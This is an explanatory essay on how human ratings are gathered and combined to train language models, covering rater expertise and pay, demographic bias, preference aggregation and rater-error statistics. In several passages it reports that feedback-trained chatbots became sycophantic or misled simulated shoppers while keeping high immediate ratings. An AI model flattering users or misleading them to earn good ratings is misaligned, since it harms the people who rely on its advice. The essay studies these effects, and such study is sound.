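That defense is reasonable for some questions, since a doctor can tell whether a legal answer is well organized. But people find it hard to judge organization and accuracy separately. Hosking and colleagues found that a poor overall impression led raters to mark more factual errors. The note about missing knowledge helps only if someone uses it to set aside the rater's view on accuracy, and Google did not explain in its statement what happens to the notes. Ratings used only to measure a system also matter, because a company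 that sees a good score has less reason to look for errors.

Nine months later, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for the Guardian, in an article that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater had 15 minutes per task, down from 30, to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer with less than a week of training, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Another worker said he had recently been told to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and math, subjects he knew nothing about. If his account is right, some raters were judging more than the parts they understood.

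That worker was a "super rater", the higher of GlobalLogic's two tiers. Super raters started at $21 an hour and generalists at $16. The higher tier included teachers, writers and some people with PhDs in physics, and workers told Bansal that it had grown from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000. But an advanced degree in physics is of little use for rating an answer about chemotherapy.

Google again said that the ratings did not directly affect its models. But *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) cites a WIRED report that more than 200 of these contractors lost their jobs, amid concerns that they had been helping to train their replacements. If an AI rater is trained on human ratings, one person's guess about astrophysics can influence many later scores.

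### The market for specialists

Other companies now hire people who work in the relevant field. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places doctors, lawyers and social workers in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe similar hiring of lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. Bianet also lists investment bankers and journalists.

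Mercor says its professionals earn more than $95 an hour on average. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the company pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At $95 an hour, that is about 85 minutes of work a day, so the job is probably a sideline for most of them. The best offers are much higher, with recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

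Platforms' median hourly rates on 4 December 2026 ranged from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing and from $20 to $141 for law, according to AITraining.jobs. Some of this variation reflects where the platforms hire. Whatever the price, a buyer should ask how the vendor selected its raters and whether they have practiced in the relevant specialty.

### How often specialists agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually careful process for selecting experts. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, on tasks such as writing a legal memo or preparing a financial forecast. The experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and a strong résumé, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

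Graders from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly. They weren't told which was which, although the model's style sometimes revealed it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's verdict was scored as 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores. By this measure, agreement averaged 71% between experts and 66% between an experimental AI grader and the experts.

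Two people who tossed coins and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time, so 71% agreement is less impressive than it looks. If each comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert independently finds the answer with probability p, then two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.71 gives a p of about 0.82, which means a single expert would be wrong in nearly one comparison in five.

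That estimate counts every disagreement as a mistake, but the graders were also judging structure, style and relevance, on which two good lawyers can reasonably differ.

The 71% agreement rate also falls within the range for less specialized raters, which was 63% to 77% in the three RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues reviewed. The tasks were different, so this doesn't mean that experts add nothing. Laypeople who are all persuaded by answer B's confident tone would agree perfectly and be wrong. A developer should therefore choose between groups of raters by testing them on questions with known answers, rather than by comparing how much they agree.

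### Matching raters to questions

| Rater | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | Cheap, and many people can rate the same answer | Can't check specialist claims |
| Trained generalist | Can apply detailed guidelines consistently and look up simple facts | May guess on unfamiliar subjects |
| Specialist | Can spot errors that sound plausible | Costs more, and may overlook what a beginner needs |
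| Panel of specialists | Reveals disagreement and reduces individual mistakes | Multiplies the cost of a specialist |

Crowdworkers are well suited to judging whether an explanation is clear or a joke is funny. Trained generalists suit tasks with a long rulebook, such as checking whether an answer followed the user's instructions. The developer needs a specialist when a mistake could hurt someone and would be hard for a non-specialist to notice. A panel is worth its cost mainly for close decisions, or for the questions with known answers used to test other raters.

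Raters on a panel should record their own verdicts before they discuss them. GlobalLogic held meetings to settle differences between raters, and one worker told Bansal that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. The article also quotes Casilli, who says that people with more cultural capital or motivation can sway a group. A developer that keeps only the agreed rating can't tell whether the raters reached it because of the better argument.

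Like the "cannot tell" button, a skip button keeps guesses out of the data but lets raters avoid slow tasks. Requiring an answer ensures that every task gets rated. A developer can get most of both benefits by letting raters skip only the question about accuracy, which then goes to someone else, while they still rate clarity and tone. This is close to what Google asked of its raters, except that no one has to judge facts they can't check.

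Raters who don't realize they are wrong won't skip a question, so the developer also needs to route questions by subject. Routing should take account of the answers as well as the question, because a request like "Help me write to my landlord" can look like a writing task even though one of the answers makes a legal claim. A developer can check its routing by sending specialists a random sample of the questions it kept for laypeople and measuring how often the specialists disagree with the lay verdict.

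### The same budget spent three ways

Suppose a developer has $3,600 to label 100 pairs of answers. Generalists earn $16 an hour, as at GlobalLogic, and take 15 minutes per pair, so each rating costs $4. A lawyer earns $144 an hour, slightly above the highest median for law given above, and also takes 15 minutes, so each rating costs $36. The developer can buy nine generalists' ratings or one lawyer's rating for each pair.

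On 80 of the pairs, a layperson picks the better answer 75% of the time. The other 20 contain a convincing legal error, and a layperson is right only 40% of the time. The lawyer is right 82% of the time, as estimated above from GDPval, on both kinds of pair. When there are nine ratings, the developer takes the majority's choice.

| How the developer spends $3,600 | Correct on the 80 easier pairs | Correct on the 20 harder pairs | Total correct |
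|---|---|---|---|
| Nine lay ratings for every pair | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| One lawyer for every pair | 66 | 16 | 82 |
| Laypeople for the easier pairs, a lawyer for the harder ones | 76 | 16 | 92 |

On the easier pairs, a majority vote of nine laypeople is right 95% of the time, which is better than one lawyer. On the harder pairs it is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single layperson. Adding more laypeople lowers accuracy further, to about 2% with 99. If the developer instead trained a reward model on the individual ratings, a 40/60 split would teach it to score the wrong answer 0.41 higher than the right one.

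The two groups do about equally well overall, and the gain comes from sending each pair to the right people. If the developer sent 20 randomly chosen pairs to the lawyer, it would still get only about 81 or 82 right in total.

The advantage of routing also depends on the lawyer making as many mistakes on easy pairs as on hard ones. If the lawyer were right 95% of the time on the easier pairs, using the lawyer for every pair would work as well as routing and cost the same. If each legal comparison took an hour, as in GDPval, the lawyer would cost $144 per pair and the budget would cover only 25 pairs, so the developer would have to save the lawyer for the hardest questions.

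### When experts cannot judge either

Even experts need time to judge long work. GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some take weeks. OpenAI planned nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 for the 220 public tasks. If each comparison took an hour, grading one model at Mercor's average rate of $95 an hour would cost about $190,000. A large company can afford that for an occasional evaluation, but training needs new labels each time the model changes.

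Patwardhan and colleagues also found that experts agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models improve, the differences get harder to see, and people already miss errors in summaries and code even when they have time to read them. For some work, such as a research plan whose results will take years to arrive, nobody may be able to tell yet which of two versions is better.

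Suppose that on such a task experts pick the better answer only 55% of the time. Two of them would agree 50.5% of the time, so the developer could hardly tell their judgments from coin tosses. A majority vote would need about 160 experts to be right nine times in ten. If each expert spent an hour at $95 an hour, one comparison would cost about $15,000. This also assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently, but people with the same training often make the same ones.

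## Getting other people's needs into the ratings

Even an expert rater has to judge what an answer will do for somebody else. Suppose a user with back pain asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen. Answer A is a friendly yes, with the usual dose and a tip to take it with food. Answer B begins with questions about whether the user has kidney disease, has had a stomach ulcer or takes a blood thinner, because any of these can make ibuprofen dangerous.

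A healthy 28-year-old rater may find B tedious, even if they know about the risks, because they are picturing a user much like themselves. Income differences cause the same problem, since advice to ask a doctor is little use to someone who can't afford one.

### Who the early raters were

Developers have published little about their raters, and the best-known figures date from 2022. According to Casper and colleagues, about half of the raters OpenAI reported for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34. Anthropic hired a group that was 68% white from an initial pool that was 82% white. OpenAI also selected raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers, which makes labels more consistent but can screen out people who disagree for good reasons.

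In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues looked for signs of such choices in finished models. They asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their score for each question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of options and W is the smallest average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one set into the other. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives average scores for two OpenAI models of the time.

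| Group | davinci, trained only on internet text | text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The model trained with feedback matched each of these groups less well, partly because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It also leaned toward richer and more liberal people, while the older model was closest to low-income people.

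This pattern resembles the reported makeup of OpenAI's raters, many of whom were young and had degrees. But Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that the raters caused it, since OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models. A feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, showed no such shift. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly, including those never trained on ratings, so the near absence of older raters at OpenAI can't fully explain the mismatch.

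### Different people pick different winners

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), which links each rating to the person who gave it, provides more direct evidence. 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 models and scored their replies. The researchers then drew samples of these people, took the model each sample rated highest, and measured how well it suited everyone else.

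When everyone choosing a model came from one group, people outside that group tended to get a model they liked less. In the US data, samples of 100 white participants chose models that did slightly better for the population as a whole than those chosen by representative samples, but worse for non-white people. A developer checking only the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model was the favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

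The participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample still leaned white and Western. Rankings based on 100 people also varied a lot by chance, which is a reason to be cautious about some of the regional results, such as one model rising seven places among participants in Africa.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents newer data that covers more languages. A polling company asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among replies to everyday requests. The researchers had picked replies that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People disagreed widely within every country, but the English replies of 21 models almost all leaned toward secular and individualist values, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

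*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) lists Bangladesh, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar among the countries whose opinions models consistently match poorly. Bangladesh's inclusion is surprising because many of InstructGPT's raters were Bangladeshi. The models in the two studies differ, but when raters are hired for agreeing with a company's researchers, their ratings may not reflect their country's opinions.

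### What a pooled comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority then has slightly less to read, but poorer students may miss out on money they need for college.

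The ibuprofen question has the same structure. Suppose 60% of raters can take the drug safely and slightly prefer answer A because it spares them the questions. The other 40% have one of the conditions that make the drug dangerous. Each rater judges the answers by their own needs. The values are invented.

| Raters | Share | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can take ibuprofen safely | 60% | 1 | 0 | A |
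| Have a condition that makes it dangerous | 40% | −10 | 0 | B |
| All raters | 100% | −3.4 on average | 0 | A wins 60 to 40 |

The reward model learns from the 60/40 split and scores A 0.41 above B, so training pushes the chatbot toward an answer that leaves people worse off on average. If A harmed the minority by 1 point instead of 10, it would be the better answer by 0.2 points on average, but the labels would be the same. A is better on average only if the harm is below 1.5 points, and no number of comparisons can show whether it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the average value of answers from comparisons alone.

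They show that with more than two answers, a reward model ranks by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often. Suppose a third answer, C, only tells the user to see a doctor. The healthy group ranks the answers A, B, C, and the group at risk ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the time against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now comes first even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The ranking still doesn't depend on the size of the harm.

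Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the healthy raters all pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win again.

A developer could ask for scores instead of choices, since a model fitted to scores does learn the average. But two people may mean different things by 80 out of 100, and a rater can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

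They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on hh-rlhf, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each reply by the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. For the ibuprofen question, such a model could flag answer A as contested, but someone would still have to find out why.

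### Recruiting the people affected

Hiring raters who have kidney disease or take blood thinners can help, because they can notice problems that nobody else thought of. But they can only choose among the answers they are shown. If both answers assume a healthy user, a kidney patient can't choose one that accounts for kidney disease.

Zhang and colleagues found this problem when they produced replies the usual way, by running a model several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked one model to write four replies at once with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Fine-tuning on the more varied replies then steered models toward a chosen set of values, with win rates of about 70–90% against the original model, compared with close to 50% before. The same AI rater chose the preferred replies and graded the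 results, so the win rates show that models could learn the values but don't show whether people were happier with the replies.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. They paid the 3,603 raters $28 to $90 an hour. For part of the data, they balanced raters by age, gender and ethnicity, but that doesn't guarantee that the raters include people with a particular medical need, such as those who take a blood thinner.

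### Telling the rater about the user

A cheaper option is to describe the user to whatever rater is available. For *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025), people with professional experience in health and finance wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI rater then scored advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety on a seven-point scale. The advice scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the rater was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

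The researchers also added up to five of the user's details to the question, so the chatbot could adapt its advice. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, still about a point below the score given by a rater who knew nothing about them.

The researchers did not check the AI rater against human experts. A profile full of misfortunes might also lower the score regardless of the advice. A developer can test for this by adding a serious but irrelevant condition to the profile, such as deafness in the ibuprofen case, and checking whether the score falls.

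The profile also has to reach the reward model. If the rater knows about the user's kidneys but the reward model gets only the question, that information becomes hidden context again. If the chatbot won't have the information either, raters should reward it for asking.

### Asking users themselves

Users know more about their own lives than any rater does. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk with four versions of a Llama model, without knowing which version they were talking to. One was the original model, another was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, a third was also trained on the participant's own ratings, and the last was given a written description of the participant.

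| Version | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings and adjusted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

Training on ratings evidently gave people more of what they liked. It also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more likely to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. Participants rated replies with more of either trait higher, even after the researchers accounted for length. They rewarded specific, tailored advice about twice as strongly as sycophancy, so their ratings contained useful information as well as a preference for flattery. OpenAI encountered the same preference in 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too agreeable.

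A user who wants to hear that ibuprofen is fine will probably like answer A when they first read it, and may not know that one of their pills is a blood thinner.

Developers also can't yet save money by replacing users with a model. In the same study, GPT-4o read each participant's profile and conversations and tried to pick their favorite of the four versions. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The favorite according to a participant's own scores matched the favorite in their rankings 69% of the time.

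### Asking once the outcome is known

People may give better ratings after they have seen the results of following advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate this "hindsight feedback" without exposing anyone to bad advice. Their chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy. A second model then works out whether the product meets the customer's needs before an AI rater judges the conversation. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

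The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn the products' features only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had found out whether the product met the requirement. The researchers scored an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0 and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1.

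| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the participant | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good, even though one was misleading its customers.

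Shopping suits this method because the outcome is quick and clear. Ibuprofen, however, might cause bleeding weeks later, or never, and the bleeding could have another cause. A simulator that gives every user healthy kidneys would repeat the 28-year-old's mistake. Asking real users a month later would avoid this mistake, but those harmed most might be the least likely to reply.

### Reserving seats on a jury

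*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) changes how much each person's rating counts, whereas the methods described so far change who rates or what raters know. It trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label something new. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats with matching raters and predicts their verdicts, repeats this many times, and reports a typical result.

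Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to decide whether comments were toxic. Compared with the original dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. These juries changed 14% of the decisions. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels.

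A 12-person jury that mirrored the ibuprofen raters would have seven healthy members and five at risk, and would still choose A. If the developer reserved eight seats for people at risk, B would win. Unlike ordinary pooling, this lets anyone see how the developer weighted each group and argue with the choice. But the 14% figure shows only that decisions changed, not that they improved. The jurors never see the new case, so they can't raise a concern that the model fails to predict. The developer also can't seat kidney patients if the dataset contains none.

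### Letting the public choose principles

A developer can ask the public to agree on rules instead of counting their votes on answers, and AI raters then apply those rules. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to write principles for a model. A rule such as "ask about dangerous conditions before recommending a medicine" would favor answer B no matter how many raters found it tedious.

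Before talking to any model, PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Alignment with values averaged 54, and opinions varied widely. So the public might easily agree on a rule like "be accurate and helpful", but supporters of A and B could both claim to follow it.

Participants' stated priorities also only weakly matched the reasons they later gave for choosing replies. Their preferences were stable, since two years later 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI still reflected them. People may set aside their principles when a reply appeals to them, which is a reason to write the principles down first. Alternatively, the principles may leave out things that matter in a real conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task's design could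 also explain part of the mismatch.

### One shared standard or many

These remedies don't settle whether the information should be used to train models to one standard for everybody or to adapt them to groups and individuals. Supporters of a shared standard can point out that ibuprofen is dangerous with blood thinners in every culture. They also worry that adaptive models will tell people what they want to hear, and Santurkar and colleagues warn of echo chambers. The benefits of adapting can also be small. In *PRISM-X*, adjusting the model to each person raised ratings by only 1.5 points out of 100 compared with pooled training, and giving it a description of the person did worse than making no adjustment.

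Supporters of adaptation reply that a shared standard is never neutral, because it reflects somebody's preferences. Pooled training also made the models in *PRISM-X* more sycophantic. The gain from individual adjustment may have been small because the model had little to learn from, as the median PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons. The adjusted model also kept a clear lead over the original after the researchers accounted for reply length, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage.

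Some questions have no single best answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a grieving user, who might find a reply about faith comforting or intrusive. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used a values survey to generate about 500,000 artificial preference examples for 20 countries. Training on them reduced the gap between a model's values and the target country's by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values.

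The other side can answer that a representative reply may still be a bad one, and that a national average fits many citizens poorly because people within each country disagreed so much. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that before adapting to raters' preferences, developers should check that those preferences are stable and that raters mean the same thing by "helpful".

AI models can limit the risk of stereotyping by adapting only to what users choose to reveal. On average, *PRISM-X* participants rated the acceptability of methods based on their explicit choices at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that inferred preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

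Distinguishing between adapting to someone's circumstances and adapting to their wishes resolves part of the dispute. A single rule against recommending harmful medicines already requires different answers for people with different kidney function. The grieving user's faith is also a good reason to change the reply. The two sides still disagree about someone who takes a blood thinner, distrusts doctors and wants an answer without the questions. A model that learned only from that person's ratings would give them answer A.

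## Measuring rater error and combining ratings

Even suitable raters can produce bad labels, so developers also test raters while they work. Developers mix in test items that raters can't distinguish from ordinary tasks, then use the results to decide whose ratings to trust and how to combine the ratings.

### Testing raters while they work

A developer can set up the checks in this order:

1. Insert items with gold labels, the best available answers to a rating question. For the landlord's deposit, a tenancy lawyer would decide in advance which answer is better. Some gold items should be hard, because a rater can pass every easy one and still miss a false deadline.
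2. Show each rater some of the same items again later. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't answer from memory. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.
3. Swap the order of the answers in some repeats, and reword others without changing the meaning. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" don't make a fair pair, because the second question adds a criterion.
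4. Plant known errors. The developer changes one fact in a good answer and checks whether raters notice. Varying the type of error shows which kinds they miss.
5. Compute each rater's accuracy on the gold items and planted errors, self-consistency on the repeats, and agreement with other raters on shared items.

Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. But 20 repeats per person give only a rough estimate of that person's consistency, which is enough to find people who aren't trying but not to rank careful raters. Suppose a developer keeps only the raters who match their earlier choice at least 16 times out of 20. That rule rejects more than 99% of people who click at random, but it also rejects 37% of those who would match 80% of the time in the long run.

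Comparing a rater's accuracy with their self-consistency helps separate noise from bias. A rater who is right 75% of the time and makes random mistakes would make the same choice twice on only 62.5% of items (0.75² + 0.25²). If the rater repeats 95% of choices, most of the mistakes are stable, and asking the rater to look again won't fix them. The rater may always favor headings, for example, or misunderstand the same law each time.

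Gold labels can be wrong too. If raters who do well on other items keep failing the same gold item, the developer should check that item before dismissing anyone.

### Agreement beyond chance

Gold labels are expensive, so developers often rely on agreement between raters. Raw agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two raters check 100 answers about tenancy for false legal claims and each flags ten, they agree on at least 80 answers, even if they flag none of the same ones.

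| | Rater 2 clears | Rater 2 flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 clears | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater 1 flags | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But two people who each flagged ten answers at random would agree on about 82, because both would clear 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both would flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

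κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

A high kappa doesn't mean the raters are right. Suppose both raters treat clumsy writing as a sign of error. Each still flags ten answers, but now they flag nine of the same ones and clear the same 89. They agree on 98 answers, and kappa rises to 0.89. If the false claims are all in ten other answers that are fluently written, both raters have missed every one.

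Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. Each rater wrongly flagged ten answers and wrongly cleared ten, and so judged 80 of the 100 correctly. A developer should therefore report both the share of planted errors that raters catch and the share of sound answers they flag.

### When the rater has no opinion to measure

Some answers are neither right nor wrong because the rater has no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The researchers argue that some preference labels are similarly random, and they divide responses into four types.

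To illustrate the types, they searched the PRISM dataset, which links ratings to individual participants, for people who had scored an identical reply from the same model more than once. They found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 and sorted them by hand.

| Type of response | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
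| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task or inattention distorts the answer | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
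| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, even if it is not fully settled | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, so the table doesn't show that most PRISM ratings are meaningless. PRISM participants also scored some replies side by side, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other replies shown with it.

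A broader search found 136 pairs of ratings in which one person scored similar items at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those pairs had identical replies, and in the rest, the replies may have deserved different scores.

For the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request.

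### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

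The researchers simulated panels of five raters to produce the verdicts. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may count both sets of changes, since together they would be 28 out of about 150 prompts. If it does, removing the less consistent raters changes closer to 11% of verdicts.

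The strongest objection to this filter is that it can count sensible distinctions as inconsistency. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random groups of that person's ratings. They did not define inconsistency as changing answers on repeated items. A theme can include both a worried parent's question about warning signs and a request for instructions. A rater who gives the first 10 and the second 90 may be making a sensible distinction, but will look less consistent than someone who gives both 90.

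The filter could therefore remove legitimate views, especially permissive ones, since people with more varied ratings also tended to see less harm. The effect doesn't seem to fall on any particular social group, because age, politics, income and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. But the filter could still favor strict raters over lenient ones within each group.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds can discard valid ratings, and say that nobody yet knows whether this filtering produces better reward models. A safer filter would look for raters who answer identical items differently. Before applying it, the developer should compare the opinions of the raters it would remove with those of the rest. If they differ, the developer could give the unstable answers less weight, which is less drastic than deleting all of a person's ratings.

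Consistency checks also miss raters who reliably answer a different question from the one the developer intended. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every check that repeats earlier items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, at least for important datasets.

### Why majority votes gain less than expected

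Once several people have rated an item, the simplest way to combine their ratings is a majority vote. If five raters are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The majority of five independent raters is right about 90% of the time when each rater is right 75% of the time, but only about 41% of the time when each is right 45% of the time.

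The gain from voting can be much smaller in a real project. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 online raters check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. Voting added 5.5 percentage points, whereas the formula for five raters predicts about 15.

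A mix of easy and hard items could produce this result. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on two-thirds of the sentences and 45% of the time on the rest, for an average of 75%. A majority of five would then be right 99% of the time on the easy sentences and 41% of the time on the hard ones, or about 80% overall.

Other research suggests that difficulty is concentrated in certain items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers disagreed more about texts on which other people or AI models also disagreed. The chance that two randomly drawn labels for a text would differ was 14 percentage points higher for the texts AI models agreed on least than for those they agreed on most. These results show disagreement, but not how often a whole group makes the same mistake.

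Raters might also share errors because they all find the same wrong web page. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hard items create such a correlation by themselves. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.24, so the average of five ratings is about as precise as the average of 2.6 independent ones, and adding more raters cannot raise that number above about 4.2.

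Some of the shortfall may come from scoring. Jain and colleagues marked a sentence as inaccurate when the vote was tied and counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

A developer can look for shared errors by counting the gold items that every rater gets wrong. If five independent raters are each right 75% of the time, all five would be wrong on about two of 1,918 sentences. With the mix of easy and hard sentences above, all five would be wrong on about 32.

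### Weighting raters with Dawid-Skene

Instead of counting every vote equally, a developer can give more weight to reliable raters. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979, and it works even without gold labels:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Treating those answers as correct, estimate how often each rater gives each label when a given answer is true. For tenancy answers, this means one rate for catching false claims and another for flagging sound answers by mistake.
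3. Use these rates, and how common each answer is, to recalculate the probability of every possible answer to each item.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the results stop changing.

In the simplest case, two answers are equally common and a rater is right equally often on both. A rater with accuracy p then gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for an accuracy of 90% and 0.41 for 60%. If one rater at 90% disagrees with three at 60%, the first rater outvotes them because their weights add up to only 1.2, and the first rater's answer has a 73% chance of being correct. A rater who clicks at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

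Keeping separate error rates for each answer helps when raters make different kinds of mistakes. If a rater misses half of all false claims but never flags a true one, the method treats a flag from that rater as near-proof that the claim is false, and the lack of a flag as weak evidence that it is true.

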